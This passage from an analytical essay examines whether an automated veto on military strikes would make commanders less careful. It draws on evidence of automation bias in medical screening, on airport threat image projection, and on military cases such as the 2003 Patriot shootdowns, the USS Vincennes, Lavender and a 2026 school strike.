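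A machine key also gives observers another possible cause to consider. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes identifying the cause of a harmful outcome as a critical first step in establishing liability. After an attack on a clinic, investigators would have to consider the officer who approved it, the software that failed to block it, and whoever supplied the map.

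The human may still get most of the blame. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments on cars that a person and a machine control together. When both made a mistake, observers blamed the person more. In some of these cases the machine failed to correct the driver's error, which is close to a machine key failing to block a wrongful strike. If commanders expect to be blamed in the same way, the machine will not lower L by much.

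The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries that human operators get too much blame when a complex system they only partly control fails. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the operator protects the system's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, when the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a situation they misunderstood. A commander could be in a similar position after approving an attack on a clinic because the screen showed "no protected sites detected".

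Blaming commanders for every wrongful strike would encourage them to check for mistakes they could have found. But if no amount of reading would have revealed that the list of hospitals was out of date, the prospect of blame gives them a reason to refuse more strikes, including lawful ones, rather than to read more.

Elish's worry is compatible with a moral buffer. A commander could feel less responsible while approving a strike and still take all the blame from others when it goes wrong. That blame would come too late to make the commander more careful about that strike.

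### Distress among drone crews

People who kill by remote control appear to suffer for it, which suggests that technology does not reliably make killing feel like somebody else's act. The US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander reviews the evidence in *Conscientious Centaurs*. One study found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft in rates of mental health diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression and anxiety. A review he cites found that drone crews had psychiatric symptoms more often than crews of crewed aircraft. A former commander at an American drone base said of the war that "it's not really 8,000 miles away, it's 18 inches away", meaning the distance to the screen.

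Tine Molendijk, who studies moral injury in soldiers, describes a more mixed picture in Radboud University's *Even with AI-controlled weapons and unmanned drones, warfare remains human work*. Operators of long-range drones have PTSD symptoms less often than soldiers who fought on the ground, probably because they are not in danger. But they have trauma symptoms at least as often as fighter pilots. They see clearly that they are killing a person, and they cannot tell themselves that "it was him or me". However, Molendijk thinks they may find it easier to stand behind a precise strike that kills no bystanders.

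This evidence counts against the idea that distance makes operators indifferent, but it is much less informative about the effect of a machine key. A diagnosed illness can have causes other than guilt, such as exhaustion. Drone crews also act on human decisions, with no machine that can veto them. And someone may suffer for years over a strike that did not feel like their own decision when they approved it.

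Alexander goes further and argues that people may feel responsible even for what an autonomous weapon does without them, which he calls moral enmeshment. He starts from the French sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that a person and a tool acting together form a new actor, as a Marine and a rifle do. In the same way, a company commander can feel morally responsible for what individual Marines do out of sight. Alexander also cites bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan, who named their robots, held something like funerals for them, and asked technicians to repair the original parts instead of replacing them.

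Alexander's last argument comes from the philosophy of moral luck, which concerns judging people for things they could not control. In an example by Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will probably feel much worse than a bystander, and most people would think less of him if he didn't. Alexander expects the operator of an autonomous weapon to feel the same after it kills unlawfully. A commander might feel guilty about the machine's mistake as well as their own.

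Alexander presents this as a theoretical exploration, and it is plausible as one. But grieving for a robot shows attachment, and people can be attached to a machine without feeling responsible for what it does. The lorry driver's regret also comes after the accident, so similar regret would make a commander more careful only if the commander imagined it before approving the strike. A reliable machine may make that regret harder to imagine.

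### Whether feeling less responsible leads to less checking

Experiments have shown that people report feeling less responsible when someone orders them to do harm. The Belgian experiment found a smaller drop when a machine helped with simulated firing decisions. The second step in the argument for a moral buffer is that people become less careful, and neither result shows this.

The Belgian experiment came closest to testing both steps together, because it also recorded how long cadets took and what they chose. In the morally difficult rounds, they took 4.6 seconds on average, and more help from the machine did not significantly change how long they took or how often they attacked. The cadets felt less responsible, but their decisions were no worse. Across all the rounds, they made the choice with the lowest expected losses 94% of the time with the least help, 93% with the risk scale and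 96% with the recommendation.

The task gave the cadets little opportunity to be careless, though. Everything they needed was on one screen, and the machine never recommended the option with higher expected losses, so there were no errors to catch. With only 31 cadets, the researchers could also have missed a small change in how long the cadets deliberated.

In the circuit-board experiment, by contrast, participants were less careful but did not feel measurably less responsible. Care and felt responsibility might still be linked in real strikes, where more is at stake and careful checking takes longer. Skitka's flight experiments are weak evidence of such a link, because students who felt able to off-load responsibility made more errors.

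The die-roll experiments also don't show why people cheated much more when they could give a machine vague instructions. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers, so the obvious explanation, reduced guilt, remains unconfirmed. People may have cheated because it felt less wrong, because it was easier to deny, or because they took a dial marked "maximize profit" as permission.

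A force therefore cannot rely on its commanders' sense of responsibility to judge whether a machine key has made them less vigilant. They could sincerely say that every strike was their own decision and still read less of each file than they did before they had the machine.

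## Evidence from hospitals and security screening

Hospitals can measure how often radiologists miss cancers, rather than rely on what radiologists say about how careful they are, because most missed cancers eventually come to light. Airports can count misses by adding fake weapons to the images their staff inspect. Armies seldom have similar records of how often trained professionals miss dangers while another check is in place.

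A radiologist who reads a mammogram (a breast X-ray) as clear is like a commander who approves a strike, because a mistake by either one lets harm go ahead. When software marks a suspicious area, the mark serves as an objection, but the radiologist can dismiss it, so the software cannot block the decision as a machine key can.

### Breast screening with older software

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) analysed 625,625 American mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists had read about four fifths of them with software that marks possible cancers. They were supposed to examine each image before looking at the marks, a rule that Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, attributes to the US Food and Drug Administration. Cancer registries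 showed which women were diagnosed within a year. Radiologists found 85.3% of the cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The more worrying figures come from 107 radiologists who read mammograms with the software at some sites and without it at others. They found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, so the share they missed was about 60% higher with the software. These are final readings, made after the radiologists had seen the software's marks, so if the figures are right, radiologists and software together did worse than radiologists alone.

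Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. Only 12% of these radiologists' mammograms were read without the software. If cancer was as common in those women as in the whole study, the 89.6% figure is based on roughly 230 cancers. The sites may also have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* describes a study with results more favorable to the software, in which one radiologist using it performed about as well as two without it.

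False alarms help to explain why the software did so little good. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view, it would reveal one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists had to dismiss nearly every mark they saw, and they dismissed correct ones too. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found that radiologists ignored more than two thirds of the software's prompts. If software marks 60% of the cancers a radiologist has missed, and the radiologist dismisses two thirds of those marks, then m, the share of the human's misses that the machine stops, is only 0.2. Nobody could dismiss a true veto, but this software would have been useless as one because, with two to four false marks per woman, it would have blocked the all-clear for almost everybody.

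False alarms don't explain why radiologists might do worse with the software than without it. They may have treated unmarked areas as safe. Lehman and colleagues cite a large study that found omission errors of this kind: radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible growths abnormal if the software had not marked them.

People may also search less carefully when they know software will check after them. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* with 52 people who were not radiologists. The participants searched artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, sometimes knowing that software would then mark suspicious areas. When they knew this, they looked at significantly less of the image before the marks appeared. However, they did not miss significantly more of the targets that the software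 left unmarked, and they found many more of the targets it marked.

Searching before the machine's marks appear is close to the position of a commander in a human-first arrangement. The finding is less reassuring than the experiments in which people checked before another person and did not reduce their effort. However, the observers could search again after the marks appeared, so a shorter first search was less risky for them than it would be for a commander whose approval is final.

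### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Newer AI can suggest how to classify a whole mammogram. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

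| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The table compares results with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how these radiologists would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the figures may not apply to ordinary practice.

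Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without AI. These results concern false alarms. A commander's experience may offer less protection when the machine fails to give a warning, because there is nothing specific to doubt.

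### How a weaker reader can be part of a better system

A radiologist whom AI often misleads can still do better with it than alone if the AI is rarely wrong. In Dratsch's experiment, the AI was wrong in 30% of the later cases. At that rate, the very experienced radiologists' results average about 71% correct. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases and they responded to it in the same way, they would get about 80% right. A radiologist who responded this way and got 75% right alone would do worse with the first AI and better with the second.

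In Sweden's MASAI trial, the largest recent trial of such a system, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

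Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the usual method, and cleared the same share of healthy women (98.5%). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The 12% in AusDoc's headline is less certain. It is the reduction in "interval cancers", which appear after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the margin of error runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%.

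The trial compared whole systems, so it does not show whether AI made the radiologists search more or less carefully. Suppose a radiologist finds 70 of 100 cancers when working alone, but only 60 when expecting help from AI. If the AI's marks then reveal 20 of the 40 missed cancers, the total rises to 80, and fewer women go home with an undetected cancer even though the radiologist has become less vigilant.

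The MASAI trial is the best evidence that a machine can improve a careful human process even when people check much less. But its AI showed radiologists where to look and sent the riskiest images to a second reader. A machine key that acts only after the commander has approved a strike gives no such guidance, so any benefit would have to come from the strikes it blocks.

### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

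A doctor who relaxes because the AI is on should be able to concentrate again when it is off, but concentrating will not restore lost skill. This difference matters if a machine key fails or an enemy jams it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks growths on the screen, which then switched on or off automatically according to the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

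| Period | Colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points. The doctors could see that the AI was off, so they were not relying on it at the time. Detection with the AI on was no better than it had been before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could mislead researchers who run a trial after the AI's arrival. Those researchers would compare 25.3% with the AI to 22.4% without it and conclude that it helps, when the real change might be that unaided doctors had become worse. For the same reason, a force that wants to know what share of wrongful strikes its commanders stop on their own should measure it before they start using a machine key.

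But the doctors may not have lost any skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. The mix of patients may also have changed, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more people from their waiting lists. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so if the doctors did get worse, it was mainly at finding less dangerous growths.

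In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a better-designed study from Norway, planned in advance. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no real change between the first and last phases for this group. Neither group showed a loss of skill. The two studies used different measures, so the Polish doctors could have started overlooking small adenomas that the Norwegian measure excludes. Still, the Norwegian results make a large and general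 loss of skill unlikely. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a third study, also calls that study's results reassuring.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors might be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing blind spots. They argued that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Three of the Polish study's authors replied to this and other letters, and described their study as "hypothesis-generating".

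Polyp-detecting AI does part of the doctor's search during a colonoscopy. The nearest military equivalent is an arrangement in which the machine checks first, and commanders can get used to relying on the screen instead of looking for themselves.

### Double checks on medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a risky drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "This is 5 ml, isn't it?" and the second nurse looks to confirm it. The nurses are less likely to make the same error in an independent check, because the second nurse has no answer to copy. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) proposed a classification of checking procedures because researchers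 and hospitals use the same words for different practices.

Double checking is a common rule, but there is little good evidence that it reduces errors. Koyama, Maddox and Li (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. According to a US government summary, one of those three showed fewer errors, but NursingCenter (2019) puts the number at two. Seven of the 13 studies tested whether double checking was linked to fewer errors, and the other six looked only at whether nurses carried out the checks. Just three of the 13 separated independent checks from other kinds.

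Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses at work in a children's hospital setting for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. The study included 298 nurses and more than 1,500 patients, according to *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary by the Australian research centre PCHSS. Most of the double checks were primed, and these did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check. The study was observational, so single and primed double checks may have involved different drugs and patients. ISMP, an American medication safety organisation, responded to Koyama's review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, arguing that weak evidence was no reason to give up independent checks.

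A machine key would avoid two of the nurses' problems, because software checks every strike however busy the day is and a commander's confidence doesn't influence it. But a screen that displays "no protected sites detected" before the decision can still prime the commander, who is then in the position of the second nurse. Westbrook's results suggest that a human check made after such priming may add little.

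### Fake weapons in the baggage scanner

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags for hours and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts prerecorded X-ray images of weapons into the images of real bags. If a screener misses a fake weapon, a message appears within seconds. Screeners also get a message when they find one, so they don't search the bag for a weapon that isn't there. Regulators in many countries require the system.

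Showing screeners fake weapons is most clearly useful for measuring vigilance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe it as a way for airports to measure how well screeners detect threats. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, cites a study that used this method and found that screeners under a high workload did worse after only ten minutes. A busy targeting cell could similarly use planted files to find out how long its officers can work before they need a break.

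The evidence that fake weapons also keep people alert is less direct and comes mainly from experiments on rare targets. Kunar describes one in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. When people rarely find a target, they stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one. Planted cases should help because they make targets more common. If one strike file in 100 were wrongful, adding ten planted wrongful files to every 100 real ones would raise the share to 10% and give reviewers a tenth more files to read. If the laboratory figures applied, misses would fall from 30% to 16%.

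That gain would shrink if officers learned to recognise the planted files. Screeners who rated a sample of the projected images judged that about a quarter had visible flaws. Individual scores would also be unreliable at first. A commander who refused eight of ten planted strikes could have a true detection rate between about 44% and 97%, so a force would have to pool results across many officers or many months.

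In one study that Kunar cites, medical researchers also planted a mammogram with a known cancer in radiologists' ordinary clinical work, and the radiologists missed the cancer 30% of the time.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

Kunar tested whether people do better if they give their own answer before seeing the software's marks. Twenty students with no medical training each searched 1,000 mammograms under each of two arrangements, with cancers added to 10% of the images. In the first, the software's marks appeared with the image. In the second, the students answered before seeing any marks and could then change their answer. On average, they missed 29% of cancers in the first arrangement and 21% in the second, with no increase in false alarms.

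The improvement came from cases where the software marked the wrong place. Where the software marked the cancer correctly, committing first raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because students stuck to their first answer. Where there was a cancer and the software marked nothing, committing first made no significant difference. A machine key that fails to recognise a clinic also gives no warning, so this experiment provides little reason to expect that recording a judgement first would reduce omission errors.

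Kunar's results don't really test whether people search carelessly when they expect software to follow, because both arrangements included the software. Kunar nevertheless thinks they count against the idea. In Du-Crow's experiment, people searched more of the image when they had no software. The two results are compatible, because people who search before the software marks the image can be less thorough than people without software and still do better than people distracted by wrong marks.

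In another of Kunar's experiments, students could choose whether to see the machine's marks after their first search, and they chose to see them only 34% of the time. Their miss rate was 32%, compared with 21% when the marks always appeared. If commanders could choose when to run the machine's check, they might likewise skip it for strikes they felt sure about, including some they were wrong about.

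Trainee radiologists in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* also rated mammograms before seeing an AI's opinion. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Recording a judgement first preserves evidence of what the person thought, but the AI's reassurance can still affect their initial judgement of the next case.

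### From patients to targets

The largest difference between these workplaces and a war is how reliably people learn of their mistakes. Cancer screening programmes learn about many of their misses within a year or two, when women return with cancer, and a baggage screener is told immediately after missing a planted fake threat. A commander may never learn that a man killed as a combatant was a farmer, so armies need planted test cases more than airports do.

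Time pressure varies more in war than in screening. A commander planning an attack on a building can often wait for another drone pass, much as a radiologist with a doubtful image can ask for more tests, so the hospital evidence is a reasonable guide to such decisions. It is a poor guide to the decisions of a ship's officer with seconds to respond, who would have no time to read a file carefully even without a machine check.

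Nobody knows how common wrongful strikes are among those that reach a commander, but in Lehman's study about five mammograms in 1,000 were followed by a cancer diagnosis. The order of the checks can change how common wrongful strikes are in the files the commander sees. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed strikes are wrongful, and a machine removes 91 of them before the commander sees the rest. Only about 1% of the remaining files are wrongful, so on the laboratory figures the commander's miss rate rises from 16% to 30%. Even so, only about three wrongful strikes get through, compared with 16 if the commander had worked alone. A commander who checks first sees all 1,000 files, so this particular loss of vigilance does not occur.

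People harmed by a mistaken strike also have less power than patients to hold anyone accountable. A woman whose cancer was missed can find out who read her mammogram, complain, or sue. Airport screeners and their families fly on the aircraft the screeners protect. The relatives of someone killed in a wrongful strike usually live under another government and may not know who approved it. Commanders could therefore relax more than radiologists do when working with a machine, unless conscience or a superior keeps them careful.

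## What military cases show about human review beside automated systems

Armed forces rarely publish how carefully their people check targets, except after a serious mistake. The inquiries that follow can be very detailed, and they describe trained people making real decisions to kill with a machine's help. In these cases, the machine identified a target or estimated the harm, and a person then decided. None of the systems had a machine key, so the cases are mostly evidence about machine-first arrangements.

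### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

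The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them.

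The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without its pilot and navigator knowing. The Patriot crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace, and they had not loaded the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft used. They could have waited, and the RAF board thought the software would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*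 (2004).

Cummings writes, without separating the two shootdowns, that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. That figure is wrong for the Tornado shootdown if the RAF board is right.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s, describes how units kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference created a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the units ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for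 a ballistic missile that did not exist and hit the F/A-18.

Of these cases, this one is the closest to a two-key arrangement, although here a person could block the machine rather than the machine blocking a person. The check failed because removing the block had the same effect as firing, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An attentive officer could have made the same mistake. Arkin's override has a similar weakness, because the same input can mean "stop" or "shoot" depending on the governor's setting.

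Better evidence of misplaced trust comes from the years before the war. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory for help with the question "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced that trust to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made long before. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training never covered this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had also encouraged units to believe that it would not make such mistakes. An Army board criticised the training for drilling routines instead of teaching judgement.

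The volunteers in the cockpit experiments became less vigilant even though the researchers had warned them that the machine was imperfect. Patriot crews were instructed to trust their system, so even a crew watching closely might have approved quickly. Hawley thought the official requirement for "positive human control" had made little difference, because in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

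Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had also atrophied. This looks like the deskilling that Güneysu fears, but the briefing attributes it to what the officers practised, not to the automation.

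Two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. That is the share of shots that were mistakes. It doesn't measure how often the crews failed, because it leaves out any software mistakes they caught. Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile attacks with about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 20,500 for a missile, and the crews had believed it every time, they would have shot down two friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles. If it made more mistakes than that, the crews must have caught some of them.

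Investigators and scholars disagree about the main cause. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss of the Tornado, although other systems might have prevented it. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the dead transponder and poorly planned flight routes. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the military buys and develops its software. The Defense Science Board conceded that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

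After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the extra approval made anyone safer. The Army later taught trainees to question the software's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

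### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system tracked the airliner by radar, measured its altitude and received its transponder code. The crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was and whether it was a threat.

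Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. On this account, the crew trusted the machine too little. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* gives much the same account, but Kahn co-wrote both, so they are not independent.

The official inquiry contradicts them on an important point. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the sensor data were accurate but that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. People still had to make that judgement. The crew drew the wrong conclusion from correct readings, but they did not overrule Aegis, because it had not identified the plane as an airliner.

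The first mistake came when an operator announced an F-14 because his console had registered a transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the same airport, because the console kept querying the area around the runway until somebody changed its range setting by hand. One officer suggested that the supposed F-14 might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification.

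Another operator then reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the readout in front of him. He later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and had less than a minute to make his final decision.

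The adviser's mistake resembles the loafing of people who check something after a trusted partner has checked it, more than automation complacency, because he relied on a colleague and ignored the machine's correct reading. The captain had also moved his best air-warfare officer to a different seat and put an inexperienced officer in the old one. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that this had removed a double check on the information reaching the captain.

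Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal and issued the adviser a letter of censure. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, because only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and that decision, and because the aircraft could still have attacked from its true altitude. The defence secretary had the letter withdrawn.

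Cummings blames the display. It did not show how fast the target's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic in their heads or on paper. The investigation partly supports her. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended adding a sign for "ascending" or "descending". The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. But according to Crist, a quick look at the adviser's own console would still have shown that the altitude was rising.

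A machine key might have blocked the launch if its rules had protected any climbing aircraft that sent the kind of transponder code airliners use. However, Crowe noted that an attacker might send such a code as camouflage. A captain who believed his ship was under attack would also have had strong reason to override the machine, if the design allowed it.

### Software that estimates civilian harm

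The software planners use to estimate collateral damage is the closest thing in service to a machine that clears a strike. McNeal's *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* describes an American process that combines intelligence about the target with the known effects of the weapon and refines the estimate in stages. For planned attacks, the aim is to keep the chance of seriously wounding or killing civilians below 10%. If the estimate is too high, planners can, for example, choose a weapon with a smaller blast.

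The commander still has to decide whether the inputs are right and whether the attack justifies the expected harm. A low estimate can make both questions seem settled. Even when the estimate is accurate, low risks add up over many strikes. A force that carried out 500 strikes, each with a 10% chance of seriously hurting civilians, should expect to do so about 50 times. If the file wrongly describes a clinic as a barracks, the software may calculate the bomb's effects correctly but omit the patients from its estimate of civilian harm.

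"Bugsplat" is military slang for the area that software predicts a weapon will damage. Emery, in *Probabilities towards death*, calls it a myth that better technology makes Western warfare inherently more ethical, and contrasts this myth with the principle of due care, the effort an attacker owes to civilians. A low damage estimate can be mistaken for that effort. A commander who sees one may feel that the ethical work is finished, without asking how old the intelligence is or whether the attack could wait. This is an example of what Cummings calls a moral buffer, and armed forces already use the software.

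Defenders of the method reply that it saves lives. McNeal argues that, when planners follow it, the process dramatically reduces collateral damage and makes political leaders answerable for the results. In *Guest Post*, a summary for the legal website Lawfare, he says commentators' descriptions of targeting did not match the rigorous steps he knew the military took. The law also requires a forecast, because proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expects beforehand rather than the harm that results, as Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains. A commander without software would still have to estimate that harm, and the estimate would probably be worse.

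McNeal accepts that combat sometimes prevents planners from following the process. When they do follow it, it could protect many civilians and still make commanders less curious about what the estimate leaves out. To test for this effect on commanders, researchers would have to compare how carefully they examine the same strikes with and without an estimate.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Its sources, anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew that about one identification in ten was wrong. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts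 had to examine each target independently.

Later reporting has cast doubt on the 20-second figure. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the early claim that reviews lasted only seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to require for an identification. They discuss this only briefly and give no alternative review time, so the true figure is still unknown.

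Even if the original report was right, it is not clear evidence of complacency. The officers said the army had given them broad permission to adopt Lavender's lists without examining why the system had chosen each person. An officer with that permission could approve a name in 20 seconds without trusting the machine. Checking the target's sex would also catch very few errors, since a male teacher the system had wrongly marked would pass.

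### The US war against Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, which was beside or inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the toll at 165 or more and attributes the strike to Tomahawk cruise missiles.

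Artificial intelligence played a large part in the campaign. US officials confirmed that it processed intelligence and helped analysts identify potential targets, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). The Maven system reportedly cut the time some information took to reach senior commanders from hours or days to minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. But it is unclear whether AI had any role in choosing the school, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

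*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the targeting. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, thought the compound had probably come from a list that the military had built up over decades and that its lawyers review. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources, including Iranian business listings, mentioned the school. Analysts either missed these signs or did not add them to the targeting database.

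Human reviewers normally look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a detailed software comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested one for the Minab target. The sources were describing usual practice, so the time reviewers spent on this target is also unknown.

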